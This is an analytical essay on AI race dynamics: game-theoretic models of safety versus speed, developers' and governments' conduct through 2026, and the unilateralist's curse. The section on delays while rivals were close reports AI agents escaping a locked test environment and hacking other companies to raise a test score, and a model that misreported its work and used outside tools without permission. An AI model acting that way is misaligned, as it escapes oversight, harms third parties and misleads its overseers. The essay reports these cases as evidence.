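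Each state would then prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make restraint the best choice in every case. The values here follow their written definition.)

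If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less each side needs to trust the other, which is why they think inspections need not be perfect.

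A rational state can also choose to race. Suppose the US puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if the US doesn't at 20%. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it builds its own. Inspections that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision. But a government that put the risk of losing control at 1% would have to be almost certain that China had stopped before it would hold back. So the hopeful version of the argument depends on leaders both believing that the danger is large and being able to check on each other.

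### What the model leaves out

An essay on Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line. Militaries keep accumulating capabilities, and rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer the leader's work. If a team loses little by coming second, enmity in the model's sense is low and there is less reason to skimp on safety. Coming second may even have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competing firms may try to get ahead by releasing AI too early, but may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

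However, when a race has no single winner, the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both sides then take less care, because caution slows a state down as much as before but removes only part of the danger. If two bitter enemies know neither their own capability nor each other's, luck plays no part, and winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, then at µ = 1 each chooses a safety level of 0.25, compared with 0.50 when only the winner's AI poses a risk.

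The model also assumes that every point of safety takes one point off a team's score. In practice, some precautions help a company compete, as training chatbots on human ratings did. A racing company would keep those precautions and drop the ones that only slow it down, such as long tests for unlikely catastrophes. Stafford and colleagues also found that when rivals are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer can tempt the rivals to use them, which cancels part or all of the benefit.

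At maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success, which is hard to accept if the disaster is human extinction. If a disaster is instead worth −D rather than 0, rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 again gives the original model with an enmity of e/(1 + D). With D = 1, two teams at maximum enmity behave like the two teams in the last row of the table, and with no information the risk falls from 0.50 to zero. A team that fears disaster more takes more care because its choice of s affects whether the disaster happens.

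In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also made disaster worse than defeat, and let two states choose only between pausing and racing, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. Some of their cases match the 2013 results, with both states pausing if they fear catastrophe enough and racing if they fear it too little. Between these extremes, they found a trust dilemma and a case in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to overtake. Greater fear of disaster works like lower enmity, so the more important change from the 2013 model is probably the all-or-nothing choice, which rules out a gradual slide to lower safety.

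*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. The catastrophe has the same effect on every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. This makes sense if the risk is the same either way, for instance because a rival will deploy regardless. The two models therefore differ on whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk.

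Finally, the teams in the 2013 model choose once, at the same time, so none can respond to what another does. *To regulate or not* (2019) spread development over many rounds and found that developers behave differently when the finish is near than when it is far off. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) let two firms adjust their speed at any moment. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

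In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a race at full speed is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing down. Between these thresholds, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to sustain a safe pace.

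The game behind the experiment with human players has the same pattern. If each player must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is stable once the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe development reaches about 52%, but mutual unsafe development also remains stable until that risk reaches about 92%.

In the 2013 model, a team can use information about a rival only to learn how close the race is. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop for good, and found that if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection can also hurt at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop. In their later model, firms build more capable systems in private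 and deploy them after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, and at intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible to sustain.

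## Whether AI developers and states have behaved as the race model predicts

In the 2013 model, a developer gives up precautions because it might otherwise lose to a rival. Shorter safety tests, weaker promises and earlier releases support the model only if pressure from a rival caused them. A company might also test faster because it has automated the work, or drop a promise that turned out to be impractical. It would be evidence against the model if a developer accepted a delay that hurt its position, for safety, while a rival was close enough to benefit.

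### Shorter tests and weaker promises

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models. Eight people who knew the process told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough. One of the GPT-4 testers said testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

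OpenAI's lead had shrunk in the meantime. In early 2023 no other company had released a model as good as GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with its own four months later, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Testing time fell as the gap narrowed, as the model predicts when developers can see how close they are. But this evidence covers one company over two years, and that company also moved from rare, large product launches to frequent updates.

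The release of GPT-4o gives better evidence of motive. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that safety staff had to fit their tests into a single week, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Google had hurried a year earlier, when it was behind. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, an online research summary, says that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared and released its own chatbot, Bard, in three months. Bard made factual errors in its first public demonstration, which embarrassed Google but was far less serious than the disasters in the model.

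Companies' safety rules also take account of what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment added little to the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. OpenAI still uses and revises the Preparedness Framework, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

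The clause resembles the sequence in the 2013 model in which each team lowers its safety in response to the other. However, two companies that both followed the clause would not lower their safety in this way, because each would wait for the other to go first. A careless third company would have to start the process. The others could then lower their safety to just above its level, so the least careful developer would strongly influence how careful everyone else was.

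In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them, but in February 2026 it stopped making that commitment unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pushed ahead. As TIME described the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. That is close to the 2013 model's result when teams' capabilities are public knowledge, in which only a team with a clear lead can be careful. Kaplan's reason for the change is also the one in the model, and it came from a company that had built its reputation on caution. It could still be an excuse, since a company would rather blame its rivals than admit that the safeguards were too hard to build.

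### Delays while rivals were close

Evidence from the summer of 2026 counts against the race model. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened network controls and monitoring. It kept some larger runs on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

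In early August OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. In late September Fortune reported that agents had escaped again and that OpenAI was pausing training a second time.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).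 It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

In the 2013 model, a team that is slightly behind has a strong incentive to take the risk. OpenAI was arguably in that position, and it gave up a finished and more capable product. This is evidence against the model, but it is weaker than it first seems, for two reasons. First, business customers do not want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so fixing these faults also improves the product. The fixes may therefore be among the precautions that help a company compete, which the model leaves out. Second, the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

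The two-week training pause is harder to reconcile with the race model, since customers would not have noticed if OpenAI had kept training. Rivals were about as close in July 2026 as in April 2025, when testers were getting only days, but OpenAI had since seen its own system attack other companies. The teams in the 2013 model know from the start how dangerous carelessness is, so they never learn from a near miss. Later models fit the pause better because their developers take more care when they come to fear disaster more.

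### Rivals who say they want to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading companies to find a coordinated way to pause AI development, writing that "it would be good for the world to have the option", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). In July employees of the leading companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures by thezvi's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks for government help with a joint slowdown.

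The signatories prefer a slower pace for everyone but think they cannot slow down alone, as the race model would predict of people caught in such a race. Their statement is also testimony about the mechanism from more than a thousand people who can see it at work, though it is clearly weakened by the fact that it excuses them from doing anything by themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was less forgiving when he left the industry in September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

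*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the petition. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. He had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. If that worked, competition would raise safety standards, not lower them as the race model predicts. The essay is partly an admission that it had not worked well enough. Amodei still thought Anthropic's approach worthwhile, but he now wanted the industry to give risk prevention time to catch up.

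Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him the same day. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains from a freeze, which would explain Amodei's essay but not why Altman and Musk, who were behind, welcomed it. Perhaps they expected nothing to come of it, since agreeing in public commits a company to little. Steps that place a real burden on a company are more convincing signs. Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access"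 to check Anthropic's safety practices, and Altman promised similar oversight. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them.

The calls for restraint led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the public exchange of 12 September, together with the July petition, amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which gives customers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption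 from competition law.

The plaintiffs and the companies agree that competition speeds up progress. The complaint describes the alleged agreement as one to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce". They disagree about whether the faster pace is dangerous. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that in a competitive market each company must answer for its own safety, and that the real danger is leaving safety to private deals among powerful firms. The race model suggests that their argument is wrong if a disaster would harm everyone, because a careless company would then bear only part of the harm.

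Armstrong and colleagues recommended in 2013 that teams build trust and agree on common aims, but did not discuss whether that would be legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned ten months before the lawsuit that fear of competition law might deter joint safety testing and information sharing, even where these clearly help. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Altman thought companies could start without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. The law can therefore keep a race going even when the developers would like to stop, and the model does not include this obstacle.

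### What the US government did

American officials have been unusually open about trading caution for speed. In one of his first acts in office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which called for fewer regulatory barriers. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, described the trade-off in almost the same terms as the race model when he said, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected the September calls for a slowdown.

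These statements name a rival as the reason for taking fewer precautions, which is the motive the race model predicts. But the Trump administration favoured light regulation of most industries, so it may well have removed AI rules without any Chinese competition. It is also unclear how much this sped up the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety rules campaigners want next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are, would add a burden of perhaps 1%. If so, a country would gain very little by abolishing safety rules, so a rational racer would keep them.

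### How long does a lead last?

In the model, teams have a reason to take risks because one of them wins and the rest lose. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, object that AI competition has no finish line. They argue that the only lasting way to win a military race would be to conquer or disable the rival. They also give examples of how quickly knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's methods to follow o1, because competitors could see from o1's release that the approach worked. Other companies copy more directly, by training models on a leading model's answers. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, in more than 16 million exchanges.

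If the leader's discoveries soon help its followers, speeding up advances everyone and gives the leader little advantage. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives conditions under which each side would be right. It models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Some forces close these gaps, such as the spread of technology and delays in putting capital to work. Others widen them, because a country that uses AI more widely learns from that use to improve its AI and can spend the profits on more hardware.

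An example with invented numbers shows the threshold between the two outcomes. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each year the spread of knowledge removes 30% of the lead while the leader's advantages add 20%. After five years the lead is about three and a half months. If the leader's advantages add 40% instead, the lead grows to almost ten months over the same period and keeps growing. The starting lead is the same in both cases, so the size of today's gap is weak evidence of who will dominate.

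Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of combinations of assumptions and found both patterns. AI that rapidly improves itself is enough to make a lead permanent, but reinvested profits can have the same effect. A follower also achieves much more by acting while the gap is small. However, the RAND model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. It therefore covers the prize for winning but not the danger of racing, which is the subject of the 2013 model.

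So far, leads among AI developers have been short, which favours the critics. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson could reasonably treat it as normal for companies to change places at the top of the rankings every month. Amodei told ChinaTalk early in 2025 that the United States had three to five companies at or near the frontier and that China now had one. In a later paper on the contest with China, Anthropic described Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence, although it thought democracies had a substantial lead in computing power.

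Self-improving AI might still give one developer a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt it would, because returns usually diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the improvement. But in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and by September Amodei thought that progress had sped up sharply over the summer. These are signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research. They don't show that the leader gains more from this than its followers do, which a permanent lead would require.

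The behaviour of companies and governments depends more on what they believe about the prize than on whether they are right. A developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will cut the same corners as one that expects it correctly. Companies also feel pressure without the prospect of a final victory, because they can lose customers, investors and staff to a rival this year. The 2024 launch of GPT-4o suggests that OpenAI was willing to hurry somewhat for a one-day advantage over Google.

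### A race that belief helped to create

Some critics think American companies partly invented the race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the idea of a race to seek government funding and oppose regulation. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

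Chinese policy gives these critics some support. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. A state project on the scale Altman described would need the country's computing power gathered in one place, and the government has made no concerted attempt to do this. Several Chinese companies do want to build human-level AI, but with far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

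The lobbying doesn't refute the race, because a claim can serve its speaker's interests and still be true. China's plans could also change quickly if its leaders came to see AI as decisive. Amodei worries about races and also wants to deny China advanced chips. He told ChinaTalk that the two positions were compatible and that he was troubled by a race between equals. In the 2013 model with public knowledge, a wider gap does let the leader be more careful, but Stafford and colleagues found cases in which holding back a bitter rival makes that rival take more risks. The American companies are plainly competing with one another, whether or not China is racing.

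Like the early researchers, Arbel and Tokson think racing makes developers careless, and this is their greatest concern. They also warn that believing in a race can start one. When one country speeds up to defend itself, the other sees a threat and speeds up too, and each then has evidence that it was right to believe in a race.

The usual precedent is the "missile gap", a false alarm in the late 1950s about Soviet long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. Satellite photographs ended the scare in 1961, but the programmes it had encouraged continued. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force until it had more launchers than the Americans. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary since 1961, said that with better information about Soviet plans the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He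 also described how each side's preparations provoked a reaction from the other, whatever either intended.

The mistake about missiles was about how many there were, which a satellite could check. Anybody can test a Chinese AI model once it is public, so a similar mistake about the models China has already released would be hard to sustain. Mistakes about what its government intends are easier to make and harder to correct. One anecdote suggests that American statements affect those intentions. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

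## The unilateralist's curse: why many independent decision-makers act too often

Developers in the race model take risks to beat each other. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group can do harm without rivalry, even when all its members want only what is best for everyone. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences or help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

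Anyone who knows a secret can reveal it, even if everyone else would keep it. The decision then falls to whoever thinks best of revealing it, who is also the person most likely to have overestimated the benefits. The more people who could take a harmful step, the greater the chance that one of them misjudges it badly enough to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) had already set out the model and most of the arguments about a year after AlexNet.

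### The model

Suppose N actors can each take some step. Its true value, V, is positive if the step would do good overall and negative if it would do harm, but nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors and as likely to be too high as too low. An actor takes the step if its own estimate is positive. If V is negative and each actor has probability p of wrongly arriving at a positive estimate, the probability that at least one of them acts is

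P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a step is harmful, with V = −1, and actors' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor takes the step only if its error is above +1, so p is about 0.16, and an actor alone would decide correctly 84% of the time. The probability P that at least one actor takes the step is about 0.50 with four actors, 0.58 with five and 0.82 with ten.

The actors in this model are neither selfish nor biased towards optimism. The average of their estimates is close to −1 and gets closer as the group grows, but the highest estimate rises, from an average of +0.16 among five actors to +0.54 among ten.

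Actors are less likely to take more harmful steps. At V = −2, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is only 11%, but with twenty actors it is 37%, so even very reliable actors can fail as a group if there are enough of them. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) applied the idea to the laboratory creation of a relative of the smallpox virus, and worried about the one scientist in a hundred who pursues research that ought to be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1% chance of misjudging such a project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%.

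The model resembles the winner's curse, a well-known problem in auctions. Several companies bid for an oil field that is worth about the same to all of them, and each has its own rough estimate of how much oil is there. The highest bidder wins, and has probably paid too much, because the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. The main difference is that a company that overpays loses its own money, while an actor who misjudges a dangerous step spreads the loss over everyone.

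The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five actors must all agree to a beneficial step with V = +1, and each vetoes it when its own estimate is negative, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from honest disagreement about the common good. The curse is therefore not a general argument for caution, since a review panel that lets any single member stop a publication is biased against publishing.

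### The historical examples

Until the late 1970s, the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb was a secret that probably only four governments knew. In 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article explaining it. The editors believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. The government won an injunction in March, although the writer, Howard Morland, maintained that he had used only unclassified sources, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to a senator, and a local newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The government gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives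 Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, and *The Progressive* published its article in November.

A court had stopped one publisher, but this achieved nothing because others were able and willing to publish. This fits the model well, though the later publishers knew about the dispute and some may have been reacting to the censorship, so their decisions were hardly independent. It is also unclear whether publication was a mistake, and Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say.

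They were more confident about the example of rabbits in Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner there, imported some from England for hunting and a "touch of home". Many others could have done the same, but mainland Australia still had almost no wild rabbits. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) used genetic evidence to confirm that his consignment of 24 started the invasion. They also describe numerous earlier introductions, beginning with five domestic rabbits in 1788, but those rabbits either died out or stayed near where people had released them. Unlike them, Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, which probably made them better at surviving.

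This makes the example weaker than it looks. Colonists had been releasing rabbits for seventy years with little harm, so Austin had some reason to expect no harm from a few more. He was not a lone optimist whose neighbours had considered releasing rabbits and decided against it. The number of people acting still mattered, because each release was another chance to bring in the wrong kind of rabbit. But this was a series of people taking the same risk until one release went wrong, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the person who judges the action most favourably decides for the whole group.

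The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a better example of the error the model describes. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to believe that the danger of a German bomb justified telling colleagues, and doing so set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

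### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a remedy called the principle of conformity. People who care about the common good and could each take a step alone should become less willing to take it, enough that the group no longer acts too often. The same applies to people who could each block a step. Actors can follow this principle in several ways, which require different amounts of contact between them.

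The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is often impossible, because they may not know who the others are. Sharing the evidence may also be the action they disagree about, as with the HIV discovery. And people who have heard the same arguments can still disagree.

Actors who cannot talk to each other can correct their own estimates. An actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else takes the step, so it should estimate the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it not worth taking. Careful bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the true values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors, and that every actor follows the same rule. Two actors should then go ahead only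 if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. For four actors facing a harmful step at V = −1, this lowers the chance that someone takes it from 50% to 9%. It also lowers the chance that someone takes a beneficial step at V = +1, from almost certain to 94%.

This correction requires a good idea of how many others could act and how reliable they are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that most people could do the calculation. Their third approach, "comply in action, defy in thought," lets people keep their own opinion of the step but asks them to defer to the group on whether to take it. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. American biologists did something like this in 1974. They agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed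 the dangers, and they settled on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February. National laws help less with a step that affects the whole world, because the country with the most favourable opinion of it is the most likely to allow it.

The table below shows how groups of five would perform under the same assumptions. The last column is the share of the value they lose compared with actors who know the true value of every step.

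| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial step (V = +1) does not happen | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| One actor, picked at random, decides | 16% | 16% | 29% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold, about 1.1 | 8% | 5% | 17% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| All share their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 1% | 9% |

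Even picking one person at random to decide is a large improvement, and a simple vote achieves most of what full sharing does. In a mailing-list message titled *Unilateralist*, Sandberg (2012) had ranked these methods in the same order from rough calculations. He added that he enjoyed seeing the paper reach "a conclusion I intuitively do not like"; he disliked it because he would rather act alone than defer to a consensus.

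A vote also requires deciding who should take part. If only people able to take the step vote, the result may be biased towards taking it, since some people never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. This also excludes others who would have to live with the consequences. But if the decision concerns a dangerous secret, outsiders cannot judge it without learning the secret. Bostrom and colleagues left open the question of who should vote.

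### Independent errors and naive actors

The formula is elementary probability, so events cannot refute it, but the model's assumptions about people could be wrong. It assumes that they judge independently, act on their own estimates without allowing for what others may think, share a goal, and have nothing else holding them back.

Errors are rarely independent, since experts read the same studies and talk to the same colleagues. Suppose half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a source they all share. At V = −1, the chance that somebody acts then falls from 58% to 41% for five actors and from 82% to 54% for ten. If they share the whole error, the chance stays at 16% however many actors there are. So adding ten laboratories that think alike is less dangerous than the basic model implies. But shared errors also weaken the remedies, because people who have all made the same mistake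 will repeat it when they vote.

The assumption that people act naively on their own estimates matters even more, as the online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* shows with a simpler model. A step is equally likely to be good or bad. All the actors want the right outcome equally, and each receives a private signal that is correct with a fixed probability. Suppose there are five actors with signals that are 75% accurate, and one of them gets a favourable signal. Its choice matters only if the other four hold back. If the others simply follow their signals, all four must have had unfavourable ones. The chance that the step is good is then less than 4%, so a rational actor would not take it.

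However, if everyone reasons this way, they all hold back regardless of their signals. Their inaction then gives no information about those signals, so the actor should trust its own after all. The solution is for each actor to act on a favourable signal only some of the time, a possibility that Bostrom and colleagues had mentioned in a note to their working paper. With fifteen actors and signals that are 75% accurate, each should act on a favourable signal about 15% of the time. A harmful step then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own signal and 2% if they decide by majority vote.

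As the number of rational actors grows, their chance of taking a harmful step levels off at about 42%, whereas for naive actors it approaches certainty. For rational actors with 90% accurate signals, it levels off at about 24%. Rationality limits the damage from adding more actors, but it is much less effective than talking to each other. The essay accepts the 2016 result and objects mainly to people who repeat it without mentioning that the actors are naive.

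The essay cites some evidence that real people are not entirely naive. In experiments, individual jurors adjusted to the fact that their vote matters only in certain cases, and a study of federal auctions found that companies bid very rationally. The auction evidence is probably of little relevance to dangerous research, because companies bid again and again and lose money when they get it wrong. A scientist may face a decision about a dangerous discovery once in a career, without knowing how many others have made the same discovery, and other people would bear most of the harm.

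### Would conformity have made history better?

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that if everyone in the past had followed their principle, the world might not be better off. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version also said that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation".

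Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, notes that the published paper on the curse dropped Galileo and most of the earlier version's discussion of science. Hornbein argues that people are already discouraged from acting alone by pressures such as loyalty to friends, the urge to conform, and punishment for dissent, which can range from lost funding to execution. A general principle of conformity, in Hornbein's view, would further hinder progress. Hornbein thinks people already understand the dangers where special caution is justified, as with weapons technology, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to specific harms.

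Some people who replied to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* questioned whether such cases are examples of the curse. In the model, everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. The Church did not share Galileo's aims, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. This is a good answer for those two cases, but it also means the principle applies to far fewer cases, since people who oppose a risky step often have their own interests at stake.

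In another reply, a commenter argued that if most people take their opinion from a single guru, an action the guru approves of looks like a consensus even though only one person has really judged it. Pressure to conform makes this worse because it removes the independent opinions that make a vote useful. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the slogan in the 2016 paper. Others argued that past experience is a poor guide because new technologies can do irreversible harm on a global scale. Somebody objected that people in every age could have said the same.

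The working paper offers two explanations for why acting alone may have turned out well in the past, and they lead to different advice. One is that people who ignored the curse were in effect making a single large gamble on science and got lucky, which is no reason to keep gambling. The other is that people used to be far too deferential, and the curse helped by counteracting this. If they still are, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspected that this deference had faded in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first. Hornbein thinks it persists almost everywhere. Neither side measured it, and the level of deference could easily differ between fields.

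In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong, who had led the work on the 2013 race model, accepted the argument but thought that society often deals with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Most new businesses fail, but an economy benefits when optimists start them anyway. International negotiations make it unlikely that one city would try to cool the planet against everyone else's wishes.

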